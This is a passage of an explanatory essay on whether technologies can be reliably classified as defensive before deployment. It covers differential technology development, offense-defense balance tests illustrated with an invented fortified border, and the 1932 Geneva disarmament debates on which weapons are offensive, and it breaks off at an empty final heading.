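# Can technologies be reliably classified as defensive before they are deployed?

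## What does it mean to call a technology defensive in advance?

A defensive technology reduces the harm others can do without adding as much capacity for harm itself. Vaccines, door locks and spam filters are ordinary candidates. Since the early 2000s, philosophers, policy researchers and technologists have urged governments, charities and companies to develop such technologies before the dangerous ones they guard against, an approach usually called differential technology development. Anyone who follows this advice must decide early which technologies count as defensive, because a grant or a rule can most easily change which of two technologies arrives first while neither has spread. The advice is of little use if nobody can make this judgment well. Classifying a technology in advance means making this judgment before wide deployment, based on what people know at the time.

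### Where the idea comes from

In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg traces attempts at something like this to the Mohists, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi in China's Warring States era. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states and taught threatened cities how to withstand a siege, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

The modern proposal dates from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which is about disasters that could destroy humanity or permanently cripple it. Bostrom argued that somebody will probably build any technology with large commercial potential, and that no ban is completely effective. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but if the ban is on tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach could destroy humanity. Governments can, however,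 influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed that they should slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that meant developing vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics first, and delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

In his 2002 text, Bostrom treated developments that help attackers and defenders equally as neutral, unless a country "we identify as responsible" makes them, in which case they are an advantage. The label therefore depended from the start on who holds the technology. His list of technologies that protect against many threats at once included superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and surveillance.

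Some items on that list have held up better than others. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) suspects that few people would now classify work on superintelligence as protective, and expects surveillance to raise risk by default. Nielsen wonders whether views on superintelligence changed more because public attention shifted than because of new evidence. Around 2002, many people worried publicly about nanotechnology, and superintelligence looked like a protection against it. Two decades later, they worried about superintelligence instead. This explanation is a guess, and Nielsen still finds it at least plausible that protective work will turn out to need superintelligence. But if a technology's classification can change because the public fears something else, it was a poor guide from the start.

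Bostrom's paragraphs became a principle for research policy twenty years later. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs et al., 2022) uses low-emission energy as its precedent. Governments and companies supported solar power partly because it could displace something harmful, and this worked: Sandberg cites a fall of about 20% in the price of a solar module for every doubling of the total shipped. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), keeps the preprint's two conditions, that someone can anticipate or identify a technology's impacts and that someone can change its timing. Sandbrink et al. describe both as only "sometimes viable". The energy precedent meets the first condition easily, because scientists had already measured the harm from fossil fuels by the time climate change became a strong motive for funding solar power.

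The idea reached a wider public through Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. His 10,000-word essay *My techno-optimism* (November 2023) replied to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen that had argued for technology and markets in general, and Fortune (2023) covered the essay within the week. Buterin agreed that delay does harm but held that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed. He called the resulting program d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. A favorite example is Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to invade and so, on Buterin's account, help it manage with a weak central government. A year later, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) restated the central aim as building technologies that shift the balance toward defense without giving more power to central authorities.

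The second half of that formula changes how technologies are classified. Bostrom recommended pursuing surveillance vigorously, while Buterin's essay describes it as a tool authoritarian governments use to find and punish protesters. The two could agree about what cameras and databases can do and still classify surveillance differently, because they disagree about which harms to count.

Buterin concedes that any sorting of technologies into offensive, defensive and neutral will be imperfect, and that one technology may play different roles over different time horizons. He defends the categories by comparing them to freedom, an idea nobody calls useless just because people argue about whether high taxes reduce it. That defense seems right for a political ideal, but it is less helpful to an official deciding on a single application, since the unclear cases are often the new ones. Nielsen notes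 that the answer is often plain for current technologies (safer aircraft engineering reduces risk), while the long-run effect of a novel technology is often very hard to predict, even though the concept was meant to guide choices about novel technologies.

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, speeding up beneficial technologies will not be enough, and someone must also slow down harmful ones. Accurate classification then matters more, because wrongly labeling a technology harmful would deprive people of its benefits. Part of Buterin's answer is to make users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for damage after it occurs, so no official has to predict which system will cause it.

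### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Writers in this field divide protective technologies by how they reduce a risk. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in a summary of their preprint, give these definitions, and Sandberg supplies everyday examples:

- A safety technology makes a risky technology less harmful by modifying it. Carbon capture does this to a coal plant.
- A defensive technology reduces the risk and leaves the risky technology as it is. Sandberg's example is car safety: seat belts, crumple zones and airbags.
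- A substitute technology gives similar benefits with less risk, as clean energy does in place of fossil fuels.

The boundaries between the categories are not sharp. An airbag is part of the car, so a reader could call it a modification. Sandberg would reply that the basic technology of the car stays the same.

When a danger comes from an adversary, the value of a protection depends on how the adversary responds to it. The car example also leaves out this difficulty, because nobody plans road accidents to get around seat belts.

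### Why the label is hard to assign early

Analysts describe contests between adversaries by the offense-defense balance, which compares how much an attacker must spend to succeed with how much a defender must spend to prevent it. Suppose a town pays one bag of silver for a stretch of wall and a besieger must pay three to break through, so the balance favors the town. If someone then invents a cannon that can break through for half a bag, the balance favors the besieger, even though the wall has not changed. The balance holds only for a given pair of opponents and a given aim, and it can differ across settings for the same product. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that a single AI system can favor attackers in one field and defenders in another.

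People often confuse defensive technology with dual-use technology, a broader category that covers anything that can serve both protective and harmful ends. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) warns against reading "dual use" as civilian-good and military-bad, because knowledge moves between fields and people repurpose it in ways that are hard to predict. Almost anything useful is dual use. Even nuclear explosives had a civilian program, the American Project Plowshare, which proposed using them for large-scale earthmoving. A funder therefore learns very little from the finding that a technology is dual use, and still needs to know which use will weigh more.

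People tend not to know what a technology will do while they can still act on that knowledge. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an essay in the *UCLA Law Review*, presents it as a conflict between the conditions for knowledge and the conditions for control. The think tank Demos Helsinki explains that early on, hardly anyone outside the development team knows what the technology may do. Later, the effects are visible, but change is slow and expensive because habits, businesses and infrastructure have grown up around the technology.

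Sandberg gives a good example of each half. The first is Pyotr Ufimtsev's work in the Soviet Union in the 1960s on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told Ufimtsev that the work had no significant military or economic value, and military censors, whose job was to assess military relevance, reviewed the manuscript and allowed its open publication. American engineers translated the book and used it for the stealth bomber. The second example is the electronic locks, or permissive action links, that the United States began adding to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s to prevent unauthorized use. The military resented the locks, installation lagged for years after it was ordered, and the people in charge may even have set the codes to a row of zeros.

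The dilemma describes a tendency, but some effects are easy to foresee and some late action still helps. Sandberg thinks it fairly obvious that solar power is roughly good and a new long-lived environmental toxin roughly bad, and suggests that foresight is easier when, for instance, the risk follows from a technology's defining feature. Sandbrink and colleagues find that reordering can be useful even after a harmful technology has spread widely.

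### Three meanings of "defensive"

People disagree over examples partly because they use "defensive" to mean different things. The word can describe what the builder intends, what the device can do, or how the device's spread affects the total amount of harm.

The builder's intention is the easiest evidence to get, since one can ask, but it is also the weakest. When Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim whether the machine gun would make war more terrible, Maxim replied that it would make war impossible. He may have meant it, but a builder's intentions do not control how later owners use the technology, and a builder seeking funding has a strong incentive to describe the work as protection.

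A device's capabilities are a better guide, and engineers can often test them before release. Sandberg borrows the term "affordance" from design, where it means an action that an object visibly makes possible. An airplane affords bombing, whatever its inventor intended. But capability depends on what else the owner has. A missile shield by itself only destroys incoming missiles. Nielsen recalls that many analysts nevertheless objected to Ronald Reagan's proposed shield, because a country with both a shield and its own missiles would have less to fear from retaliation and so more reason to strike first. Even a vaccine, which Nielsen counts as protective on balance, can become a weapon if its owner withholds it from one group or plans to spread the disease among people who lack it.

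Funders and governments care about a technology's effect on total harm, which is the meaning of "defensive" used in the definition at the start of this section. Even ordinary products can be defensive in the other two senses without reducing total harm. *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post on safety technologies, mentions large sport utility vehicles, which shift risk onto people in smaller cars, and flood barriers, which increase erosion on neighboring land. The maker of a flood barrier intends it to protect, and it does protect the house behind it, but whether it lowers total harm depends on how many people build one and who lives next door.

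Nobody can observe this last quantity before deployment. Assessors have to infer it from the builder's purpose, the device's capabilities, and a forecast of who will get the device and how their opponents will react. The exact tests scholars have proposed differ mainly in their method of inference.

### When a classification is reliable

A classification is reliable only if independent assessors agree on it, later events confirm it, and it is more accurate than a simple default guess.

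Nielsen's conversations suggest that people agree less than one might expect about which technologies are defensive. Some well-informed people told Nielsen that brain-computer interfaces are "obviously" defensive because they could help humans keep pace with AI. Others found them obviously offensive because a company or government might use them to control people. Both groups denied any ambiguity. This is one person's account, with no count of how many people held each view, but it shows why one expert's confidence is not enough to classify a technology.

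Disagreement is also more dangerous than it looks when many funders act separately. Sandberg sees an advantage in their number, because only one of them has to recognize a beneficial protective project for it to be funded. But a harmful project can also be funded if only one of them mistakes it for a protective one. If each of ten funders, judging independently, has a one-in-ten chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one funds the project is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

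Assessors can agree and still be wrong, as the Soviet officials seem to have been, so a classification must also match what later happens. This is hard to check. If a government holds a technology back, no one sees the harm or the benefit it would have brought. A technology may also protect people for ten years and endanger them for the next ten, so an assessor has to state in advance which period and which harms the judgment covers. Nielsen recommends regular re-evaluation by independent and diverse sources, and wonders whether prediction markets could help. Re-evaluation is sensible, but if assessors reach the right answer only on the third revision, when the technology is already everywhere, they did not classify it in advance.

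The comparison with a default guess guards against crediting a method for accuracy that guessing would match. One default is to take the builder's word. Suppose that of 100 projects whose builders call them defensive, 90 turn out to be so. Someone who approves all of them without review is right 90 times. An expert panel that approves 80 of the 90 defensive projects and stops 8 of the other 10 is right only 88 times, yet it has prevented most of the harm, though it also rejected ten defensive projects. Which did better depends on how much worse it is to fund a harmful technology than to turn away a protective one.

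## What tests for a defensive technology have been proposed?

Independent assessors can agree on a classification only if they apply the same test, and people have proposed at least seven. The older tests come from the study of war. Between the world wars, diplomats hoped to ban the weapons that aggressors need while leaving every country able to defend itself. In 1978 the American political scientist Robert Jervis separated two questions: whether anyone can tell weapons that protect a state from weapons that let it attack, and whether attack or defense has the advantage. For example, a fortress is easy to recognize as defensive even when cannon can knock it down.

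Jervis cared about both whether protective weapons can be recognized and whether defense has the advantage, because of the security dilemma. When a state arms to feel safer, its neighbors cannot be sure why it is arming, so they feel less safe. If protective weapons are recognizable, a state can buy them without alarming its neighbors, and if defense also has the advantage, it needs few other weapons.

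### Judging a device by what it can do

Jervis called a weapon purely defensive if it can hold off an invader but cannot enter the invader's country. Fortifications are the plainest case. Warning systems also qualify, as does Russia's choice of a wider railway gauge than its neighbors used, which complicated an invader's supply lines. The gauge would have hampered a Russian army heading west just as much, so it did not help Russia attack. An engineer with a design and a map can usually apply this test before anyone builds the technology.

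Few weapons pass so strict a test, because most can help in both attack and defense. Interwar writers therefore looked for physical features that would at least indicate which of the two a weapon does better. Mobility was a popular choice, and a committee of military experts at a disarmament conference decided that a weapon that could not move under its own power, or could move only after a long delay, could serve only to defend a state's territory. The British officer J. F. C. Fuller had divided fighting into moving, hitting and guarding. If that scheme is used as a test, a fast, hard-hitting weapon counts as offensive and a purely protective one as defensive. Basil Liddell Hart, a British military writer, argued in 1932 that the weapons to worry about were those that could break a prepared front, chiefly tanks and heavy guns. Marion Boggs's 1941 study of these attempts includes a more modest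 test, which only compares how useful a weapon is in attack and in defense.

Where a weapon is mounted can also matter. Before the United States entered the First World War, Woodrow Wilson wanted to arm merchant ships only with guns at the stern, so that a ship could fire at a pursuer but not start a fight. Jervis thought weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, and quoted a nineteenth-century Philadelphia newspaper that called sword canes useless for defense and fit only for murder.

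Physical tests are attractive because an inspector can check all of this on a blueprint. They work worst on intermediate cases. A short-range fighter aircraft cannot reach deep into enemy territory, but it can cover an army that is crossing the border, so its classification depends partly on where it is based. Tanks are even harder to classify. They can defend, since a well-placed reserve of French tanks could have cut off the German advance in 1940, but Jervis still considered them especially valuable to an attacker. France would not have needed tanks if Germany had had none, whereas Germany would have needed them even if France had had none, because nothing else could break the French lines. This argument seems good, but it depends on knowing that one country had a fortified line and another wanted to get through it, which an inspector could not learn by examining a tank.

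Physical tests also work poorly for products other than weapons. Software, for example, has no weight or range, and a copy runs as well abroad as at home.

### Comparing the cost of attack and defense

Jervis's second issue leads to a test of how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. In the best-known precise version, from 1998, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the offense-defense balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's forces. They assumed that both sides use their money and troops as well as they can, so that commanders' mistakes are not attributed to the weapons. They also let geography, the size of the forces, nationalism and the gains from earlier conquests affect the result, so technology is only one of several factors.

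By this measure, the town wall that costs one bag of silver to build and three to break has a balance of 3:1, and the cannon that breaks it for half a bag lowers the balance to 1:2. Under this test, a technology is defensive if it raises the balance. People who call a technology "defense-favoring" sometimes mean only this, and sometimes make the much stronger claim that the balance is above 1:1 once the technology arrives.

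The ratio matters partly because it affects whether an arms race ends. Jervis made this argument without figures, but a hypothetical example illustrates it. Suppose that offsetting a dollar of new enemy forces takes 50 cents, and one country adds forces worth $100 million. Its rival can restore its own safety for $50 million. If the first country treats that response as a new threat, it needs $25 million to offset it, and the responses keep shrinking until the race stops, with about $200 million spent in total. If offsetting a dollar took two dollars, each response would be twice as large as the last, and the race would have no natural end.

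Nobody can determine the ratio from a design. Prices are of limited help because they don't reflect how the buyers will fight. In the 1970s, a missile costing about $20,000 could destroy a $500,000 tank, and the first studies of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war concluded that defense had regained the advantage, but further study left Jervis unable to reach a firm judgment. Before 1914, most European leaders expected attackers to win quickly, but trenches and machine guns proved them wrong. Glaser and Kaufmann were more hopeful, arguing that analysts can estimate the ratio with the campaign studies that militaries already use for planning. Even a good estimate may not last, since the ratio can change as both sides invest more.

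### When either side might attack

Calculating the ratio requires knowing who the attacker is, but between rivals it could be either side. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter The Course Correct, illustrates this with two invented countries. To seize half of mountainous Nationplace, Countryland would have to spend three times as much as Nationplace spends on stopping it, so the balance is 3:1. But Nationplace has built its forces for attack, and Countryland is exposed. Nationplace could seize half of Countryland for a sixth of what Countryland would have to spend to prevent it, so in that direction the balance is 1:6.

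The product of the two figures is the compound balance, which The Course Correct credits to Glaser and Kaufmann:

3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2, or 1:2.

A figure below one gives both sides a reason to favor attack. If Countryland spends a dollar on attack, Nationplace must spend about 33 cents to stop it, but if Countryland spends that dollar on defense, it offsets only about 17 cents of Nationplace's attack. A dollar that Nationplace spends on attack forces Countryland to spend six dollars on defense, while a dollar it spends on defense offsets three dollars of Countryland's attack. Each country gets twice as much for its money by preparing to attack, even though Nationplace has the advantage both when it attacks and when it defends.

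The compound balance measures only which kind of spending burdens the opponent more. The Course Correct leaves the question of who attacks first to game theory and circumstances. Suppose Nationplace's attack would cost $4 billion and its defense $1 billion. The two ratios then put Countryland's attack at $3 billion and its defense at $24 billion. The compound balance is still 1:2, but Nationplace can stay safe for a quarter of what it would cost to attack, so it would probably choose defense if it only wanted to be left alone.

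To test a technology with the compound balance, an assessor has to estimate how it changes its owner's prospects in defense and in attack. The simple ratio requires only one forecast.

### The advantage of striking first

A country with a favorable cost ratio may still have good reason to attack before its rival does. Jervis therefore asked separately whether, with the forces the two sides already own, it is better to attack or to wait. Under this test, a technology is defensive if it reduces the advantage of attacking first.

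A small change in the design of nuclear missiles can affect how much a side gains by firing first. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires everything destroys 50 silos, has nothing left, and faces 50 surviving missiles. If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 67 missiles and keep 33. The two sides are equally armed in each case, but only the second case gives a large advantage to the side that fires first.

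Some of the test's results look odd. Jervis counted missiles on submarines as defensive, although they could destroy cities, because they were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets and could not find the other side's submarines. A country could build as many as it liked without endangering its rival's ability to retaliate. He counted strong protection for cities as offensive because it would weaken that ability, and analysts later objected to Reagan's missile shield for much the same reason. Submarine missiles have since become much more accurate, so his argument from their inaccuracy no longer holds.

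A reader's comment on *Beyond Defensive Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes much the same test for technology in general. The comment classifies technologies that reward a preemptive strike as offensive and those that make retaliation possible as defensive.

Designers can supply some of the information an assessor needs, such as a weapon's accuracy and whether an enemy could destroy it before its owner uses it. A bomber invites a surprise attack if it is easy to destroy on the runway, but not if it is vulnerable only in flight. The rest of the information depends on the rival's forces and on what each government believes. In 1914, the false belief that the first mover would win pushed governments toward war. An assessor who had correctly judged the power of the machine gun could still have misjudged its effect on that crisis.

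### Preserving the status quo

*Beyond Defensive Technology* classifies a technology as defensive if it preserves the status quo, whether by making it harder to disturb, detecting disturbances, or restoring normal conditions quickly afterward. This category includes insurance, which helps restore normal conditions, and fire sprinklers, which tests from the study of war exclude because an accidental fire has no attacker. Protection against deliberate attack is a narrower category within this one.

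A designer can often tell what a device will hold in place but usually not whose arrangements it will protect, and some arrangements do not deserve protection. The post raises this objection with the example of research that makes AI models harder to trick into ignoring their instructions. That research prevents criminals from misusing a model, but it could also help a dictator who uses models to monitor citizens online, because the citizens could no longer trick the models into looking away. The research is equally defensive in both cases by this test.

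The post answers that people agree about much of what is worth keeping, so most defensive technologies will probably do good. That is convincing for protection against fires and machine breakdowns, but much weaker for protection of a contested government, where the two sides disagree about who is attacking whom. The test can also count against beneficial technologies. Malaria has been part of ordinary life in many places for thousands of years, so a technology that wiped it out would overturn the status quo, but few people would want a definition that counts against it for that reason.

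### Protecting better than destroying

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin proposes building tools that are "more effective when used to build and to protect than when used to destroy." They should keep people safe without anyone having to assume that the good side is in charge. He defines attack broadly as doing things against other people's interests that they feel they must react to. He classifies nuclear weapons as favoring offense and nuclear power as neutral.

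The second demand is that a technology should not give more power to a central authority. Buterin argues that spreading technology widely while ignoring defense creates a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody posing as a protector and staying in charge permanently, but that pursuing defense through central control can make the center the source of the danger. He contrasts democratic Switzerland and the hill peoples of Zomia, in Southeast Asia, with the lords and castles of medieval Europe. A castle is excellent at keeping attackers out, so it would pass a test of protection alone.

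The comparison of uses is hard to apply because protection and destruction have no common unit, so an assessor who has measured how well a tool does each must still decide how to weigh them. The words "to build" also make the test very broad. A bulldozer would pass because it is far better at building than at destroying people, even though it isn't defensive. The demand for decentralization is somewhat easier to check early, since engineers know whether a system needs a central server or a master key, though they know less about who will end up owning most of the copies.

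### Reducing a named risk

Sandbrink et al. consider a technology worth advancing if developing it earlier, relative to others, reduces a specific risk across a whole set of technologies. They consider the whole set because technologies change one another's effects, so a device may reduce a risk only if it arrives before a certain threat.

Sandberg gives the example of encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Fully developed quantum computers will be able to break nearly all current encryption, and engineers are trying to replace it before then. An assessor can judge with some confidence, before deployment, that the new encryption is defensive, because the danger is foreseeable, the encryption acts on it directly, and it clearly matters which of the two technologies arrives first. Sandberg expects such evaluations to be good when a technology works mainly through direct effects, and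 worse for general-purpose technologies or those whose effects pass through several steps. Sandberg also observes that people who disagree about whether a technology is good often agree more about what would make it safer.

This test is easier to apply because it covers only whether a technology reduces one named risk. A funder who wants to reduce total harm must repeat it for every other danger that seems large enough to matter, and someone must first think of those dangers.

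### A fortified border

The proposed tests give different results for a fortified border, even though it looks like an easy case. The Course Correct describes a country, Countryland, that spends billions on walls and fortifications along its borders with Nationplace and a third country, Stateground. The wall changes the balance for an attack by Nationplace on Countryland from 1:6 to 1:1. The balance for an attack by Countryland stays at 3:1, so the compound balance rises from 1:2 to 3:1, and both countries now do better by defending.

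Stateground, however, has secretly stockpiled a highly contagious biological weapon. It has never used the weapon for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The wall now hinders that spread, which makes an attack much safer for Stateground.

| Test | Verdict on the wall | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps others out, cannot enter their land | Defensive | A wall cannot invade |
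| Mobility and other physical features | Defensive | It does not move and does not rely on surprise |
| Cost ratio, with Nationplace attacking | Defensive as a shift | The ratio rises from 1:6, but only to 1:1 |
| Compound balance with Nationplace | Defensive | It rises from 1:2 to 3:1 |
| First-strike incentive | Unclear | Nationplace gains less by striking first, but Countryland has less to fear if it does |
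| Preserves the status quo | Defensive | It fixes the border wherever the border now runs |
| Better at protecting than destroying | Defensive | It is almost useless as a weapon |
| Does not concentrate power | Doubtful | A central government builds and staffs it |
| Reduces the risk of invasion by Nationplace | Yes | Invasion costs more |
| Reduces the risk of a biological attack by Stateground | No | The disease is less likely to reach Stateground |

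Tests based only on the wall itself give the same result, and an assessor could apply them to the plans. The results differ once the assessor also considers what the owner does next. According to Winston Churchill, the German foreign minister said in 1936 that once Germany had finished its western fortifications, the countries of Central Europe would realize that France could not enter German territory and would change their foreign policies accordingly. The fortifications could not be used to invade anyone, and an assessor who inspected only the structures would have called them defensive. But their most important effect was to make it harder for France to come to anyone's aid, which made it easier for Germany to act in the east.

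The status quo test has a similar weakness. If Countryland seized a province last year, the wall protects the conquest. Jervis noted that in the First World War, the strength of defense made it very hard for Britain and France to push the Germans out of France. A government can also use a wall against its own people. East Germany called the Berlin Wall an anti-fascist protective rampart, but used it to stop its citizens from leaving. Buterin's demand for decentralization is the only test here that deals directly with a government's power over its people.

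An assessor who looks only at Countryland and Nationplace would miss the wall's effect on Stateground. The Course Correct puts the compound balance between Countryland and Stateground at 1:50 after the wall goes up, then averages it with the 3:1 balance between Countryland and Nationplace. The geometric mean is √(0.02 × 3), or about 0.24 (roughly 1:4), which favors attack. The ordinary average is (0.02 + 3)/2, or 1.51, which favors defense. Nobody has settled which average to use, or whether to average at all, since a single very dangerous pair of countries may matter more than any mean.

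The numbers are invented, and the scenario depends on a wall that stops an epidemic, which few real fortifications would do. The scenario shows that a wall could increase danger, but not how often this happens. The Course Correct also suggests that Countryland could remove the problem by allying with Stateground. The alliance alone would make the same wall defensive again.

### Whether a device can have a balance

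The last three tests in the table consider the world a device enters, and some writers think only such tests make sense. A balance is specific to two opponents, the ground between them and what the attacker wants. For example, Countryland faces a balance of 3:1 when it tries to take half of Nationplace, but 1:1 when it tries to take all of it, because Nationplace's small population cannot cover the whole territory. Against Stateground, which is exposed, Countryland faces 1:2. The Course Correct concludes that technologies have no inherent balance, and that peace comes more from statecraft than from invention.

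The first part of that conclusion seems correct, but a technology can still have a general tendency to favor attack or defense. When firearms spread at the end of the fifteenth century, old fortresses across Europe could no longer resist attack, whoever owned the guns. In the First World War, trenches and machine guns favored whichever army held its position. Such technologies change the balance between attacker and defender for many pairs of opponents, usually in the same direction. An assessor can reasonably call a technology defensive in this statistical sense, just as a doctor can call a drug safe even though a few patients react badly to it.

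A majority of pairs is not enough, though, because the harm in the exceptions may outweigh the benefit in the rest. Suppose the wall saves an expected ten lives in each of 99 possible conflicts, but in the hundredth adds a 1% chance of an attack that kills a million people. The wall would pass a test that only counts conflicts, even though it would save an expected 990 lives and cause an expected 10,000 deaths.

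Assessors can do this weighing early when it is clear who will attack and who will defend. The Course Correct accepts that in some conflicts, such as a lone terrorist releasing a disease, it makes sense to treat society as always the defender. A vaccine that any clinic can give makes such an attack harder almost everywhere, and the terrorist gains little by having it too. When either of two rival governments may attack, assessors have to forecast how the technology would affect an attack by each side and guess which other countries will take sides.

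## Have experts agreed on which weapons are defensive?

Military experts have agreed about extreme cases but seldom about the weapons in between. The best evidence comes from a 1932 disarmament conference in Geneva, where delegates and their military advisers had to say which existing weapons were offensive, and from a 1984 study in which the political scientist Jack Levy compared historians' classifications of eight centuries of warfare. Both groups had an easier task than a funder who must classify a technology before anyone has used it. The delegates could inspect the weapons and remember how most of them had performed in the First World War, and the historians also knew how every war had ended.

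### The question at Geneva

On April 22, 1932, the conference endorsed "qualitative disarmament," which meant selecting certain kinds of weapon to ban for all states or put under international control. It asked its land, naval and air commissions to identify the weapons that were most specifically offensive, most effective against national defense, or most threatening to civilians. Their replies, published in the League of Nations' *Conference for the Reduction and Limitation of Armaments* (1932), consist largely of statements by rival groups of delegations.

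The naval commission decided that nearly all naval weapons serve both attack and defense, and that it might be impossible to separate them on purely technical grounds because whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on a country's circumstances. It instead asked which weapons would most help an aggressor win quickly, regardless of their use to a defender. This question is easier to answer, but the resulting list can include weapons that defenders badly need.

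### Guns, tanks and fortresses

The land commission agreed unanimously that the mobile guns most threatening to national defense were those able to destroy strong permanent fortifications, which meant a caliber of about 250 millimeters for medium forts and over 320 for the strongest. The Auckland Star's *Land Armaments* (1932) therefore slightly overstated the disagreement when it reported that the commission could not reach unanimity on the offensiveness of any single land weapon. For smaller guns, different groups set the threshold at 220, 155 or about 100 millimeters, and some delegations thought guns in this range did more to protect a country than to threaten it. The largest guns were rare, and the most common caliber in the disputed range was about 150 millimeters, so the delegates disagreed about the guns that armies mostly used.

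The officers agreed much more easily on what the guns could do. According to their joint reply, a 155-millimeter shell could penetrate 45 centimeters of concrete and a 280-millimeter shell could penetrate 65. These figures did not settle which guns were offensive and which were defensive, because a country with only trenches on its border had good reason to fear a gun that a country with concrete forts could ignore.

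The proposed limits for tanks were even further apart. Many delegations wanted to classify every tank as offensive, since even a light one helps in a surprise attack before the defender has manned any positions. A group that included Britain wanted to classify only tanks above 20 to 25 tons as offensive. France set the threshold at 70 tons, arguing that nothing lighter could assault a modern fort. Its own heaviest tank, the Char 2C, weighed just under 70 tons. France also argued that the heaviest tanks could serve as mobile fortresses behind a defended line, so weight was a poor sign of offensive purpose.

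Later events supported the French on that last point, but not on their limit. Nearly all the tanks Germany used to break through France in 1940 weighed about 20 tons or less, so a ban on anything above 25 tons would have left that force intact. It succeeded because of its speed, its radios and the way its commanders massed it.

Some of the experts' difficulties were unrelated to the distinction between attack and defense. They could not find a precise technical line between a tank and an armored car. They also estimated that a well-prepared industrial country could begin, within three weeks, to mass-produce improvised tanks from tractors and similar vehicles. Poland's delegates therefore wanted any limit on tanks to also cover the use of tractor factories.

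Delegates disagreed even about fortresses, the clearest defensive case in Jervis's scheme. Germany's delegates said that a fortress near a border can shelter troops for a sudden attack and that its guns may reach the neighbor's towns. They proposed counting any fortifications within 15 kilometers of a frontier as offensive. The Belgians replied that a fortress cannot move, so a government planning an invasion would spend its money on a field army. Spain's delegates considered fortresses defensive in themselves but pointed out that they free troops for use elsewhere. The Belgian argument is a good guide to what a government intends when it builds a fortress, but the Spanish argument better describes the effects, since Germany's western fortifications freed troops in this way a few years later.

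### Ships and submarines

The naval report was inconclusive, as the Hawera Star's *Disarmament Overtures* (1932) said. Britain, the United States, Japan and Australia held that battleships met none of the three criteria, partly because countries with long coasts and vital sea routes depend on them. Italy's delegates also described their country as having long coasts and vital sea routes, but concluded that battleships met all three. Seventeen other delegations counted battleships as offensive above a certain size and gun caliber. Germany, Spain, Romania and the Soviet Union all set the size limit at 10,000 tons, but their gun limits ranged from 8 to 12 inches.

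The delegates split differently over submarines. The Americans considered them offensive because they were ideal for secret preparation and sudden attack. The French and several others called them the best defense of small and medium navies, and said that abolishing them would widen the gap between weak and strong. For China and Italy, the classification depended on other weapons, so no one could make it by inspecting a submarine alone. They said that weaker navies needed submarines for defense while battleships existed, but that submarines would become specifically offensive if battleships disappeared.

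The delegates also disagreed about aircraft carriers. Japan's delegation classified them as offensive because they are mobile airfields well suited to surprise attack. The American delegation predicted that a carrier's aircraft would be ineffective against a coast with its own land-based air force. In December 1941, Japan used six carriers to attack Pearl Harbor, which had land-based aircraft nearby.

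Britain's delegates made the other good forecast. They argued that a submarine has no room for the crew of a captured merchant ship and is easy to damage on the surface, so its captain must often either let the ship go or break the rules that protect civilians. France and others answered that captains would obey their governments' orders and that new treaty rules had settled the matter. In the Second World War, Germany, Japan and the United States all sank merchant ships without warning. The British forecast was better because it considered how the submarine's permanent physical limits would tempt captains to break the rules, and because the British had seen the same thing happen in the previous war.

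### Aircraft

In the air commission, Germany proposed a motion that all military aviation met all three criteria. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Air Armaments* (1932) reported that the German delegate cited the Treaty of Versailles, which had abolished German military aviation because of its aggressive nature. The commission rejected the motion by 22 votes to 7. It agreed only that all military aircraft can be used for attack to some extent, and that an aircraft is more dangerous the more it can carry and the better it can reach a target. The delegates could not single out bombers as offensive, because several major countries used the same airplanes for bombing and scouting.

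Seven mostly small countries, including Belgium, Sweden and Switzerland, made what looks like the most careful proposal of the conference. After examining many airplanes then in service, they concluded that almost every airplane with an unladen weight above about 1,500 kilograms met the three criteria, and that no airplane below 600 kilograms did if its engine and wings were also small. They said no simple rule could separate offensive airplanes from the rest between those limits. Bolivia's delegation pointed out that these figures meant little for aircraft taking off at an altitude of 4,000 meters.

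### Chemical weapons

A separate committee of fourteen states reached the firmest agreement, recorded in the League of Nations' *Report to the General Commission* (1932). Every member accepted that chemical weapons threaten civilians, because gas drifts out of its users' control once released. Most members also considered these weapons specifically offensive, but others thought them equally useful to a defender. The committee saw no point in pursuing the disagreement, since a weapon had to meet only one of the criteria.

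The members probably found the question about civilians easier because it was about what gas does to people nearby. They would have had to imagine a particular battle to say whether gas favors attack.

They also held that chemicals are weapons only "in virtue of the use that is made of them," since the same substances have peaceful purposes. The committee therefore recommended restrictions on using chemicals to injure an enemy and on devices built specially for that use. It accepted that police might use tear gas. Among incendiary weapons, it exempted projectiles designed to shoot down aircraft, provided that armies used them for nothing else, but added that the exemption might lapse if the conference abolished military aircraft. The classification of a shell thus depended on its target and on which weapons the other side was allowed to have.

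### Experts or governments?

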